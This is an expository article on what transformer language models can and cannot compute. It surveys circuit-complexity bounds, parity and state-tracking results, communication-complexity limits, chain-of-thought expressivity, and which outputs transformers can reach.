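The numbers at each position in one layer of a transformer depend only on numbers from the layer below. A computer can therefore process all positions of a layer at the same time, which makes transformers fast to train. But the number of layers limits how many steps can follow one another, each using the result of the one before. Llama 3.1 70B, a language model Meta released in 2024, has 80 layers, so it applies 80 rounds of attention whether a prompt has 100 tokens or 100,000. The longer prompt gets far more computation, but the extra work happens in parallel. A recurrent network, which reads one token at a time and updates a memory, would take 100,000 steps to read the longer prompt.

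Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) speculate in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that any architecture as parallel as the transformer will have similar limits.

Many tasks that people do step by step can also be done in parallel, so a fixed number of steps rules out less than one might expect. When people add long numbers on paper, they work out the carries from right to left, one column at a time. In binary, a column receives a carry exactly when some column to its right contains two 1s and every column in between contains at least one 1. A parallel method can check this condition for every column at once. Circuit complexity is the study of which tasks have such methods.

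### Three classes of circuits

A circuit here is a network of logic gates that turns input bits into output bits. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to an output. Each circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so solving a task for inputs of every length takes a family of circuits, one for each length n. Three classes of these families matter most for transformers, and in all three, circuit size can grow no faster than some fixed power of n.

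- AC0 circuits have a fixed depth and use NOT gates together with AND and OR gates that take any number of inputs. Adding two n-bit numbers is in AC0, by the rule for carries above.
- TC0 circuits also have a fixed depth but may use majority gates, which output 1 if at least half of their inputs are 1. With some constant inputs added, such a gate can test whether at least k bits are 1. Parity is in TC0, because the perceptron-style network with n threshold units and alternating signs is a circuit of this kind.
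- NC1 circuits use AND and OR gates with only two inputs each, but their depth may grow in proportion to log n. Working out whether a logical formula such as (1 AND NOT 0) OR (0 AND 1) is true is in NC1.

Each class contains the one before. AC0 is strictly smaller than TC0 because parity is in TC0 but not in AC0. An obvious fixed-depth circuit for parity has one AND gate for every string with an odd number of ones, which means more than 500 million gates for 30 bits. Merrick Furst, James Saxe and Michael Sipser proved in 1984 that no fixed-depth circuit of polynomial size can compute parity with AND, OR and NOT gates. It is not known whether TC0 is strictly smaller than NC1, but most researchers believe it is.

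TC0 is not a small class. It contains sorting, multiplication and division of whole numbers, as Strobl, Merrill and colleagues (2023) point out in their survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?*

### Parity under hard attention

Hahn (2019) proved the first limit on transformers of this type in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*. The main theorem is about hard attention, in which each head (one of several attention mechanisms that work in parallel within a layer) gives all its weight to the position with the highest score. This is a simplification, since real transformers use soft attention, which gives every position some weight. But the heads of trained models often put most of their weight on a few positions.

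In a single-layer transformer, the answer comes from the last position, which holds an end marker, so its query is the same for every input of a given length. For each head in turn, some bit value at some position gives the highest score still possible. Fixing that bit at that value makes the head attend to it whatever the remaining bits are. With 64 heads, this fixes at most 64 bits, so in an input of 1,000 bits at least 936 no longer affect the output. Flipping one of them changes the parity but not the answer, so the transformer is wrong on one of the two strings.

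With more layers, every position has its own heads, and fixing one bit for each would use up the whole input. Hahn uses a probabilistic argument to show that fixing a small, well-chosen share of the bits is enough to control where all the heads in the lowest layer attend. He then removes that layer and repeats the argument for the next. After the last layer, at least 99% of the bits (or any other share below 100%) can remain free while the output depends on only a bounded number of them, however long the input is. Any long enough input therefore has free bits that do not affect the output. The same method shows that transformers with hard attention cannot recognise correctly nested brackets.

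The weakness of this proof is how quickly c grows with the number of layers. Removing a layer turns a dependence on c bits into a dependence on at most c(2^c·kH + 1) bits, where H is the number of heads and k is a constant that the proof needs to be large. Even with one head and k = 1, the bound goes from 1 to 3, then 27, then 3,623,878,683. So for three layers, the proof guarantees a failure only on inputs of several billion bits. Failures could start much earlier, but the theorem is no evidence that they do. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) also says that Hahn's limits appear to take hold only at unrealistic input lengths.

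### What soft attention adds

Soft attention can count, so it can decide whether most of the input bits are ones, a task outside AC0. If a head gives every position equal weight and the values are the input bits, its output is the fraction of ones, which can then be compared with 1/2. Yiding Hao, Dana Angluin and Robert Frank proved in 2022 that everything hard attention computes is in AC0, so it cannot do this task on long inputs.

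Hahn's result for soft attention is weaker. If the functions inside the network have bounded steepness, changing any one symbol except the last changes the final output by at most a constant divided by n. In a string of 1,000 bits, for example, flipping one bit moves the fraction of ones by 0.001. As strings get longer, the probabilities that the transformer assigns after odd and even strings must approach each other. This limits the transformer's confidence, but it can still classify every string correctly, because giving "odd" a probability of 50.01% on an odd string and 49.99% on an even one is enough. Hahn explains that he could not prove more because showing that soft attention cannot evaluate logical formulas with perfect accuracy would settle whether TC0 and NC1 differ.

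Suitable weights for parity do exist. In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) constructed a soft-attention transformer that recognises parity perfectly. Its position encoding, the information about position that the network adds to each token, includes the number i/n at position i in a string of length n, and a sign that alternates from one position to the next. If the string has k ones, the average of the bits is k/n, which matches i/n at position k, and the sign there shows whether k is odd.

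Chiang and Cholak also made the answer confident by using layer normalisation, a standard component that rescales the numbers at each position and can magnify small differences. Practical implementations add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero, which bounds the magnification. This version leaves the constant out, so it falls outside Hahn's assumptions.

Numerical precision also matters. Between 1/2 and 1, the common 16-bit format can only represent multiples of 1/2,048, so in a string of more than 2,048 bits, some neighbouring counts round to the same fraction. A network that stores the fraction as one such number then cannot recover the parity. Many theorists therefore let the number of bits per number grow in proportion to log n, which is enough to store a count or a position but not the whole input in one place.

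### Why log-precision transformers lie in TC0

Under this assumption, Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a circuit of fixed depth can simulate any transformer with a fixed number of layers. Suppose the transformer stores c·log₂ n bits at each position. The circuit reproduces each layer as follows.

1. A string of c·log₂ n bits has only n^c possible values. A circuit can therefore compute any function of it from a lookup table, with one AND gate for each value and one OR gate for each output bit. The depth is 3 and the size is polynomial.
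2. The attention score between two positions depends on the contents of both, or 2c·log₂ n bits. A lookup table with n^(2c) rows computes it, and the circuit has a copy of the table for every pair of positions.
3. Turning scores into shares requires their total. Threshold gates can add n numbers in a fixed depth, which AND, OR and NOT gates cannot do with polynomial size.
4. More lookup tables divide each score by the total and multiply the result by the value at that position.
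5. A second addition sums the n weighted values.
6. A last lookup table replaces the small network that processes each position after attention.

If one addition takes depth a, a transformer with d layers becomes a circuit of depth 3 + (9 + 2a)d. This depth does not depend on n, so the transformer's task is in TC0. The lookup tables work for any function of so few bits, so the result covers every choice of weights and every way of scoring attention. Merrill and Sabharwal also show that one small program can print the circuit for every n, a property called uniformity. Without uniformity, a family of unrelated circuits could have the answers to uncomputable problems built in.

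A polynomial size can still be very large. Each position in Llama 3.1 70B holds 8,192 numbers of 16 bits each, or 131,072 bits in total, so a lookup table for them has 2^131,072 rows. For an input of n = 1,024 tokens, that is about n^13,107. The theorem remains valid, since it only needs the exponent to stay the same as n grows, but it gives no information about inputs of any particular length. Merrill and Sabharwal note this limitation and add that transformers may easily solve small cases of the tasks their results rule out.

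The bound excludes only tasks outside TC0. Multi-digit addition is in AC0 and hence in TC0, so *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is wrong to list it among the tasks that bounds of this type put out of reach. The bound also doesn't show that transformers can do everything in TC0. Merrill and Sabharwal offer a partial converse, showing that a transformer with 2d layers can evaluate any threshold circuit of depth d if the input includes a description of the circuit.

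### C-RASP, a guarantee from below

To show that a transformer can do a task, someone has to supply the weights. C-RASP is a small programming language that makes this easier, because every program in it translates into a transformer with soft attention. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, describe it as follows. Each position holds true-or-false values and whole-number counts, and the program can combine and compare these. Information moves between positions in only one way, by counting the positions so far at which some statement B is true:

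C(i) = #[j ≤ i : B(j)].

Correctly nested brackets, which defeat hard attention, need only a few lines when there is one type of bracket:

- opens(i) = #[j ≤ i : symbol j is an opening bracket]
- closes(i) = #[j ≤ i : symbol j is a closing bracket]
- broken(i) is true if closes(i) > opens(i)
- breaks(i) = #[j ≤ i : broken(j)]

The program accepts the string if, at the last position, opens equals closes and breaks is 0. For the string "())(" it computes:

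| Position | Symbol | opens | closes | broken | breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ( | 1 | 0 | no | 0 |
| 2 | ) | 1 | 1 | no | 0 |
| 3 | ) | 1 | 2 | yes | 1 |
| 4 | ( | 2 | 2 | no | 1 |

The totals match at the end, but breaks is 1, so the program rejects the string.

In the translation, each count becomes an attention head whose query and key weights are all zero. All the scores are then equal, so the head returns the fraction of positions at which B is true. Both fractions at a position have the same denominator, so comparing them gives the same result as comparing the counts. The same weights therefore work at every length, given enough precision.

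Transformers may be able to do a task even if no C-RASP program can. Real attention constantly picks out positions by their content, but attention in C-RASP always spreads evenly and cannot do this. Altabaa and colleagues prove that one retrieval task needs an exponentially large C-RASP program, while transformers with ordinary soft attention solve it efficiently.

### Why the results seem to conflict

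Someone who reads only the headlines of these papers will find that transformers cannot compute parity, that they can, and that nobody has ruled it out. Each statement is correct for a different mathematical model:

| Source | Attention | Other assumptions | Result for parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hahn | Hard | Any precision and position encoding | Impossible on long inputs |
| Hahn | Soft | Bounded steepness | Confidence vanishes as inputs grow |
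| Chiang and Cholak | Soft | Position encoding with i/n and alternating signs | Possible with perfect accuracy |
| Merrill and Sabharwal | Any | Precision proportional to log n | Not excluded, since parity is in TC0 |

Which of two tasks is harder can depend on the theory. BAPO, a theory that Altabaa and colleagues discuss, splits the input at any point and allows a fixed number of bits and a fixed number of selected tokens to cross from the first part to the second. Parity is easy in BAPO because one bit summarises the first part, while majority is hard because a count needs about log n bits. With soft attention, majority is the easier of the two, since it takes one average and one comparison. BAPO models how information flows in language models, but no theorem connects it to the transformer.

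### Tracking five shuffled objects

One task that is probably outside TC0 is tracking the order of five cups in a row, labeled A to E. Each input token is an instruction to rearrange the cups, and the correct output is their final order. Starting from ABCDE, swapping the first two cups gives BACDE. Moving every cup one place to the right, with the last going to the front, then gives EBACD. Swapping the third and fifth then gives EBDCA. Mathematicians call the 120 possible rearrangements, together with the rule for combining them, the group S5.

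A machine that reads one instruction at a time can do this easily, since it only has to keep track of which of 120 orders the cups are in. Tasks that a machine with a fixed number of states can do this way are called regular languages. Parity is another, with two states. But parity depends only on the number of ones, while the result for the cups also depends on the order of the instructions, so counting how often each instruction occurs is not enough. For example, reversing the order of the first two instructions above changes the result from EBACD to AEBCD.

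The task is in NC1 because a circuit can combine neighbouring instructions in pairs, using a fixed-size subcircuit for each pair. A list of 1,024 instructions becomes 512, then 256, and after ten rounds a single rearrangement is left.

The shuffled-cups problem is also NC1-complete, meaning that very simple circuits can rewrite every other problem in NC1 as a question about shuffled cups. David Barrington proved this in 1989. He represented a bit by a list of instructions that leaves all the cups in place if the bit is 0 and moves them in a five-cycle if the bit is 1. Repeating a five-cycle moves each cup through all five places before it returns to where it started.

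An input bit becomes a single instruction. Appending the reverse of the five-cycle computes NOT, because the cups then move only when the bit is 0. AND combines a list with the effect P and a list with the effect Q by carrying out the first, carrying out the second, undoing the first, and then undoing the second. If either bit is 0, the moves cancel. If both are 1, and P moves cups along the places 1→2→3→4→5→1 while Q moves them along 1→3→5→4→2→1, the combined effect is 1→3→2→5→4→1. Because this is again a five-cycle, the construction can continue gate by gate through the whole circuit.

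Each level of gates makes the list at most four times as long, so a circuit of depth 10 becomes a list of at most 4¹⁰ (about a million) instructions. For depth log₂ n, the list has at most n² instructions, which is polynomial. With four cups or fewer, repeated combinations of this type always cancel eventually, and tracking the cups is in TC0.

If TC0 ≠ NC1, every log-precision transformer with a fixed number of layers must fail to track five cups for some number of shuffles. If one never failed, the task would be in TC0, and by Barrington's construction so would every problem in NC1. This theorem is conditional, and it does not give the number of shuffles at which a particular transformer must fail.

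### Depth that grows with the logarithm of the length

*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves that a transformer with 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers can recognise any regular language on inputs of length n, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The transformer uses the pairwise combination described above, so each doubling of the input length adds four layers. Making the network wider does not help in the same way, because a transformer of fixed depth remains in TC0 even if its width grows as a power of n.

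By this formula, 32 layers are enough for 64 instructions, and 80 layers are enough for 262,144. The paper's introduction gives larger figures of 107 and 440,000 instructions, apparently because it leaves out the rounding. If the network must repeat the same block of eight layers, the formula becomes 8⌈log₂ n⌉ + 9, and 80 layers are enough for only 256 instructions.

An 80-layer transformer can, with suitable weights, follow five cups through a quarter of a million shuffles. The claim that "transformers cannot track state" is therefore wrong for inputs of ordinary length, if it means that no suitable weights exist. The construction behind this result idealises attention by dividing it evenly among the highest-scoring positions, and it does not show whether training would find these weights.

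Merrill and Sabharwal also study graph connectivity, the problem of deciding whether a path joins two nodes. They show that 2⌈log₂ n⌉ + 18 layers are enough for a graph of n nodes, using the same path-doubling method as for connected figures on a retina. By this formula, 32 layers are enough for up to 128 nodes and 80 layers for up to about 2.1 billion, which they describe as practically unbounded. However, the construction also needs n³ blank tokens as working space, about 2 million for 128 nodes and about 10²⁸ for 2.1 billion, so input length would become the obstacle long before depth.

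Transformers of logarithmic depth probably cannot solve every problem that ordinary algorithms solve efficiently. For example, they could not compute the output of a circuit of any depth from its description and inputs unless NC = P, which would mean that every problem with an efficient ordinary algorithm also has a very fast parallel one. Most researchers doubt that NC = P.

### Counting the bits that attention carries

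Other arguments are based on how much information attention can carry from one part of the input to another. They need no unproved assumptions, because they rely on proven lower bounds from communication complexity on how many bits people must exchange to solve a problem when each holds only part of the input.

Clayton Sanford, Daniel Hsu and Matus Telgarsky applied this to a single attention layer in 2023. According to Peng and colleagues' summary, the layer can find two numbers in a list that add up to zero modulo some large number, but not three. If the modulus is 100, for example, the position holding 17 can attend to a position holding 83. With three numbers it would have to find a pair, but attention scores one position at a time. The proof uses the fact that two people who each hold n bits must exchange about n bits to find out whether they both have a 1 in the same place. The limit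 appears at fairly short input lengths, but Peng and colleagues say that people don't want language models for this task.

In a function composition task, a prompt lists each person's mother and each mother's profession, then asks for the profession of John's mother. Let g map people to their mothers and f map mothers to their professions, with each function defined on n items. We can divide the prompt among three people, so that Grace holds the facts about g, Faye holds the facts about f, and Xavier holds the question. Each attention head computes a weighted sum of values divided by the sum of the weights, and both sums split into a part from each person. Faye can therefore represent all her facts by sending, for each head, the d numbers in her part of the weighted sum and the one number in her part of the sum of the weights. With H heads and p bits per number, her message has H(d + 1)p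 bits.

Faye doesn't know whose mother the question is about, so her message has to determine all of f. There are n^n possible functions, which takes n log₂ n bits. For n = 4 there are 256 functions, so a message of 7 bits, with 128 possible values, must be the same for two different functions. These differ for at least one mother, and if the question is about her, Xavier gets it wrong for one of them. So a single layer cannot compose all functions if

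H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n.

Each layer of Llama 3.1 70B has 64 heads of dimension 128. With 16-bit numbers, the left side is 64 × 129 × 16 = 132,096, and n log₂ n passes this at about n = 9,950. Peng and colleagues also prove a minimum error rate for randomly chosen functions, which rises slowly beyond that point:

| Items n | n log₂ n | Guaranteed error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | 118,000 | none |
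| 10,000 | 133,000 | 0.2% |
| 20,000 | 286,000 | 18% |
| 100,000 | 1,661,000 | 31% |

With 32-bit numbers, the limit moves to about 18,600 items. A prompt with 9,950 items contains 19,900 facts. At seven tokens per fact, that is roughly 139,000 tokens, slightly more than the model's maximum of about 128,000, though the prompt would fit if the facts were shorter.

More importantly, the theorem covers only one layer, and the model has 80. If each fact is a single token, two layers are enough, since the position with the question can retrieve John's mother in the first layer and her profession in the second. Peng and colleagues present the result as a possible root cause of hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce. In their opening example, a model gave the wrong birthday for Chopin's father although the prompt contained both necessary facts. The theorem cannot explain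 that error, because two facts are far below the bound.

Assumptions about position encoding can much further reduce the information that one half of the input needs from the other. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) contains a theorem about an idealised transformer in which position matters only through local and periodic patterns. On an input of length 2N, this transformer can compute all its layers for the second half using at most C·log N bits from the first half, where C depends on the transformer but not on N. Checking whether two halves of N bits are identical takes N bits of communication, so every transformer of this type fails on long enough inputs.

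*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) proved the first limit on ordinary transformers with several layers that does not rest on a conjecture. The task is a chain of L lookups, each of which needs the result of the one before. The prompt lists the lookup functions in reverse order, starting with the function for the last lookup, which is by far the largest. In a decoder, the type of transformer behind today's language models, positions cannot attend to later ones, so what the model computes at the early positions cannot depend on what the question will require.

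Chen and colleagues show, one layer at a time, that the later positions receive the same messages under many different versions of the early functions. After L layers, the last position holds the same values for versions that have different correct answers. A decoder with L layers therefore fails if Hdp ≤ n^(1/2^(4L)), whereas one with L + 1 layers can succeed with very few heads and small dimensions. An encoder, whose attention runs in both directions, needs only on the order of log L layers because it can combine neighbouring functions in pairs. The proof depends on the one-way attention of decoders. A comparable bound for encoders would imply a breakthrough on circuits that complexity theorists have sought for decades.

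This shows that an extra layer can greatly reduce the size a transformer needs, but the result applies only to impractically long inputs. In Llama 3.1 70B, Hdp = 64 × 128 × 16 = 2¹⁷. If the model had only two layers of this size, the condition would require n to be at least (2¹⁷)²⁵⁶ = 2⁴³⁵², or about 10¹³¹⁰ tokens, and each further layer would multiply that exponent by 16.

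## What changes when a model writes out intermediate steps

The limits in the last section apply to a transformer that must answer in a single pass. A language model that writes a chain of thought runs all its layers again for every token, and each run can use the tokens written before it. With 80 layers and 1,000 intermediate tokens, the model can perform about 80,000 rounds of attention in sequence instead of 80. A circuit that simulates the whole process gets deeper as the chain gets longer, so the proof that places transformers in TC0 no longer applies.

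The written tokens also act as memory. A result from the top layer can return to the bottom layer only as a written token. With a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, as in Llama 3.2 1B, each token carries only about 17 bits. But every token stays in the context, where later positions can attend to it, so the memory grows with each token written.

### One bit per token

To find the parity of 10110, a model can write down after each input bit whether the number of ones so far is odd. This gives 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, and the last bit is the answer. Each new bit is the XOR of the previous written bit and the next input bit, which two hidden units can compute. Attention only has to fetch two bits, so even hard attention is enough, although it fails on parity in a single pass.

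A model can track the five shuffled cups in the same way. It writes the current order of the cups after each instruction and uses a lookup table to find the next order. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, prove that for any regular language, some transformer can recognise it this way, writing n + 1 tokens for an input of length n.

The difficult part of Merrill and Sabharwal's proof is fetching the right input symbol. Attention computes averages, so it produces a position k only as a fraction k/i, where i depends on where the computation takes place. They remove the denominator with layer normalisation, which turns the four numbers (x, y, −x, −y) into a vector φ(x, y) of length 1. Only the ratio of x to y matters, so φ(k/i, 1/i) = φ(k, 1). When the query is φ(3, 1), the matching key φ(3, 1) scores 1 and the key φ(4, 1) scores 0.997.

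The margin shrinks quickly, to about 5 × 10⁻¹³ for positions 1,000 and 1,001. In the common 16-bit format, even the scores for positions 7 and 8 round to the same number. The proof therefore assumes that attention picks the highest score, however small the margin, and that precision grows with the logarithm of the total length. It shows that suitable weights exist in this idealised model, but trained transformers may well find positions in other ways.

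### What more steps add

Merrill and Sabharwal's main result relates the length of the chain to the running time of a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer with a tape of cells and a head that reads and writes one cell at a time. At each step, the machine follows fixed rules that use its current state and the symbol under the head to determine what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. Any ordinary algorithm can run on a Turing machine with at most a polynomial slowdown.

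In their simulation, each written token records one step of the machine: the new state, the symbol written and the move. The transformer does not store the tape, so it has to reconstruct the symbol under the head from these records. Suppose the head starts at cell 0 and the first three tokens record "write 1, move right", "write 0, move right" and "write 1, move left". The moves add up to +1, so the head is now at cell 1. The latest step at cell 1 was the second, which wrote 0, so the machine reads 0. Attention can add up the moves and find the latest step at the current cell.

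A chain of t tokens can therefore do whatever a Turing machine does in t steps. Conversely, a Turing machine can simulate the transformer in about (n + t)² steps, because each of the n + t passes looks at no more than n + t positions. If CoT(t) stands for the problems that transformers can solve with t written tokens, then, up to logarithmic factors in the upper bound,

TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME((n + t)²).

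| Written tokens for input length n | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| Proportional to log n | Nothing outside TC0 |
| Proportional to n | Every regular language and everything a Turing machine does in linear time, but nothing that needs much more than n² time |
| Proportional to n² | Also whether a path joins two nodes of a directed graph |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the class P |

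P is the class of problems that some algorithm solves in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length n. Merrill and Sabharwal describe their result for P as the first exact match between a type of transformer and a standard complexity class. The gain from linear chains depends on the unproven assumption that TC0 and NC1 differ.

Merrill and Sabharwal proved a looser limit for logarithmic chains: transformers that use them can solve only problems solvable with a logarithmic amount of memory. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) gives the tighter limit in the table, which holds because there are few possible short chains. For an input of length 1,024, ten binary tokens can form only 1,024 different chains. A circuit can check all of them in parallel and keep the one in which every token matches what the transformer would write.

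Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) obtained a related result in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* for transformers that use a fixed number of bits per number. By writing T tokens, such transformers can solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can solve, provided the list of numbers at each position can grow with log n.

These results all concern expressivity. On learnability, Kim and Suzuki (2024) prove in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* that a one-layer transformer can learn parity in a single update when training supplies the correct intermediate bits.

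### Turing-completeness

A transformer can carry out any algorithm if the number of steps is unlimited. Pérez, Barceló and Marinkovic proved this for hard attention in *Attention is Turing-Complete* (2021), using one written step for each step of a Turing machine. The network has a fixed number of units and weights, as in the earlier version of the result, *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (2019).

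The proof assumes exact fractions of unlimited precision, a position encoding that contains i, 1/i and 1/i² for position i, and no layer normalisation. Merrill and Sabharwal object that a real transformer cannot represent an ever-growing number such as i, because layer normalisation keeps its internal numbers bounded. Jiang, Hahn and colleagues later proved the result for ordinary soft attention in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025). For arbitrary inputs, their transformer needs a position encoding based on the distance between two positions.

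Unlimited length is the assumption that matters most in practice. If each token carries out one machine step, a context window of 128,000 tokens holds at most 128,000 steps. A processor performing a billion simple steps per second finishes that many in about a ten-thousandth of a second. Turing-completeness therefore shows that some transformer can run any given algorithm with a long enough chain of thought, but it does not show that any particular computation fits into a chain of feasible length.

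### How many steps a task needs

Some problems in P need very long chains. Complexity theorists have proved that some problems in P take about n⁶ steps on any Turing machine, and by Merrill and Sabharwal's upper bound, those problems need chains of nearly n³ tokens. This argument rarely applies to everyday tasks, because hardly any specific problem in P has a proven lower bound of this kind.

For hard attention, Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, prove bounds on specific tasks without unproved assumptions:

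| Task | Length of the shortest chain |
|---|---|
| Parity of N bits | Proportional to N |
| Product of two N-digit binary numbers | At least proportional to N, at most to N log N |
| Median of N numbers | Proportional to N |
| Finding whether a path exists in a graph with V nodes and E links | Proportional to E log V |

The bound for parity extends Hahn's method of fixing input bits. Suppose an input has a million bits, and fixing 100,000 of them makes every internal number depend on only a few of the rest. Suppose also that fixing another 100 bits is then enough to determine any one written token. Determining a chain of 1,000 tokens requires fixing at most another 100,000 bits, so at least 800,000 bits remain free even though the whole chain and the answer are determined. The answer is therefore wrong for some of these inputs, as in Hahn's proof.

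With these numbers, the argument rules out only chains shorter than 9,000 tokens. For networks with several layers, the number of bits to fix per token can be far more than 100, which makes the guaranteed minimum much lower. So the theorem proves that the chain must grow in proportion to the input, but not how long it must be for an input of ordinary size.

Amiri and colleagues also show that, with hard attention, regular languages in AC0 need no chain of thought, while all other regular languages need one whose length grows linearly with the input.

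These bounds do not hold for soft attention in general, since Chiang and Cholak's transformer computes parity without a chain of thought. It is an open problem whether soft attention allows much shorter chains that models can also learn through training.

The BAPO theory, which limits how much information crosses from one part of the input to the next, gives a different list of problems that need long chains. *Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) proves that parity needs no chain in this theory, but three other problems need one of linear length: majority, graph reachability, and finding two numbers in a list that add up to zero with the last one, modulo some large number. Following a sequence of lookups needs a much shorter chain, because each lookup takes one token. Ten lookups in a table of 100,000 entries need about ten tokens.

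Tomlinson and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on the three tasks with linear bounds, at sizes from 5 to 101. Without reasoning, its accuracy fell to chance as the inputs grew. With reasoning, its accuracy was nearly perfect, and the number of reasoning tokens grew roughly in proportion to the input. This agrees with the theory but does not show that the model needed so many tokens. When it reasoned in its visible answer instead, 200 words were enough for near-perfect accuracy on the largest reachability and number-matching problems, but 100 were too few.

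### Looped layers, blank tokens and tools

A looped transformer applies the same block of layers repeatedly before it produces a token. This adds sequential steps without adding text, and every position takes part in each step. By the formula in the last section, a transformer that repeats a block of eight layers can follow about a million shuffles of five cups with 169 layers in total, while the chain described above needs about a million written tokens.

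Blank tokens, such as a row of dots before the answer, add working space but no sequential steps, because their content is known in advance and the model can process them all in parallel. A transformer of fixed depth with polynomially many blank tokens can still only solve problems in TC0. Amiri and colleagues prove that a transformer with hard attention needs more than any polynomial number of dots to compute parity, although a linear number of meaningful tokens is enough.

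External tools remove the bound on written tokens by doing work the model would otherwise have to write out. A model that can run code needs only a short program to count the ones in a file of any size. The theorems about chains of thought still hold for the network, but they no longer limit the combined system. Tools can also supply memory, and Merrill and Sabharwal cite a 2023 proof by Dale Schuurmans that relies on external memory.

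### Outputs that no prompt produces

One limit remains no matter how long the chain is. In *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026) call a sequence of tokens accessible if some prompt makes the transformer write exactly that sequence under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. The prompt may be any list of m vectors, including vectors that match no real token, but tiny changes to it must not change the output.

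The argument is a count. Suppose that each vector has d numbers between −r and r, and that the transformer cannot tell apart numbers that fall in the same interval of width ε. It can then distinguish at most (1 + 2r/ε)^(dm) prompts, and each of them leads to one output. A vocabulary of V tokens allows V^n sequences of length n, so some sequences are inaccessible once

n > m · d · ln(1 + 2r/ε) / ln V.

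For Pythia-160M, a small language model, d is 768, V is 50,304 and r is about 63.6. If ε is 2⁻¹⁰, the spacing of 16-bit numbers just above 1, the threshold is about 836 tokens for each prompt vector. Beyond that threshold, each additional token divides the upper bound on the accessible share of sequences by 50,304. Some sequences remain accessible at every length, because a short prompt can still lead to a very long output.

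In the plain-language summary of *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, Meyer and colleagues write that most possible sentences are "structurally inaccessible" to language models. For prompts of limited length, the same is true of any deterministic program. With a vocabulary of V ordinary tokens, there are only V^m prompts of length m, so no such program can use them to produce all V^n sequences of a greater length n. Writing out intermediate steps does not raise this limit, because the prompt determines those steps too.

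To test the linear relation, Meyer and colleagues kept each model's weights fixed and searched for one to five prompt vectors that would make it reproduce a given text. They tried 20 texts for each combination of text length and number of vectors. The success rate stayed high up to a certain text length, then dropped sharply. For Qwen-2.5 1.5B, the length at which half the attempts succeeded grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of vectors, both for passages from books and for random tokens.

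The basic formula overestimated the slope for book passages by a factor of 8 to 20 across seven models. For Pythia-160M, the factor was 9.2, which implies about 90 tokens per vector. A refined version, which measures the region the model's internal vectors occupy and how unevenly tokens divide it, reduced the factor to between 4.6 and 10.8. The abstract's figure of less than 10 holds for five of the seven models. Part of the remaining gap may arise because the search can miss a prompt that exists.

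Sampling from all tokens gives every sequence some chance of appearing, but an inaccessible sequence never has a probability above 50%. A higher probability would require every token in the sequence to have a probability above 50%, so greedy decoding would produce it. Meyer and colleagues do not analyse tools. A tool that copies a file can deliver text that the model could not write itself, and anything a tool returns to the context counts as additional input.

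Copying is harder for the theory to explain. Meyer and colleagues trained models to copy random strings of length up to 50 and then tested them on longer ones. Accuracy stayed near 100% on short strings and fell abruptly past a length that differed between models. S-shaped curves fitted the results well, with a median R² of 0.95. But the linear bound does not rule out a correct copy, because the prompt contains the string and is therefore at least as long as the output. Accumulating errors could also produce such a drop. If a model gets one token in 1,000 wrong, it copies 95% of 50-token strings perfectly, but fewer than 1% of 5,000-token strings.

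Meyer and colleagues prove a second theorem that covers prompts of any length. It assumes that a transformer cannot distinguish two prompts, however long, if the overall distributions of their vectors are close enough. The number of accessible sequences is then finite, but the threshold is proportional to (1 + 4r/ε)^d. For Pythia-160M, with the same r and ε as before, the threshold exceeds 10⁴¹⁵⁹ tokens, and it would still be about 10⁵³⁶ if ε were as large as r. A limit at such lengths cannot explain why models fail to copy strings that fit in their context windows.

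They also offer an alternative assumption, that deleting or duplicating a small enough fraction of a long prompt's tokens never changes the output. If that fraction is 1 in 1,000, a model must give the same output for a string of 1,000 tokens and for that string with one token missing. It then cannot copy both correctly, so for copying, this assumption nearly presupposes the failure it is meant to explain.

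## Theorems that rest on unproved assumptions

Some of the limits above hold only if a conjecture is true. For example, log-precision transformers of fixed depth must eventually fail to track five shuffled cups if TC0 ≠ NC1. Complexity theorists rely on conjectures because they can prove so little about general algorithms. Nobody has proved that any problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions an efficient algorithm can check, needs circuits whose size grows faster than linearly with the input (Chukhin, 2026, *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth*). In October 2026, several of the most widely used conjectures turned out to be false.

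### What remains when an assumption fails

A conditional theorem has the form "if A, then B". When B is a limit on running time, the proof is usually a reduction, which converts any fast algorithm for one task into a fast algorithm for another task that is hard if A is true. If someone refutes A, the reduction still works, but a fast algorithm for the second task is no longer ruled out. The theorem then no longer supports B, although B has not been shown to be false. *Deterministic Parameterized Inapproximability of the Shortest Vector and Minimum Distance Problems* (2026) makes this distinction for its own topic, where the bounds on running time depend on the refuted hypotheses but the reductions do not.

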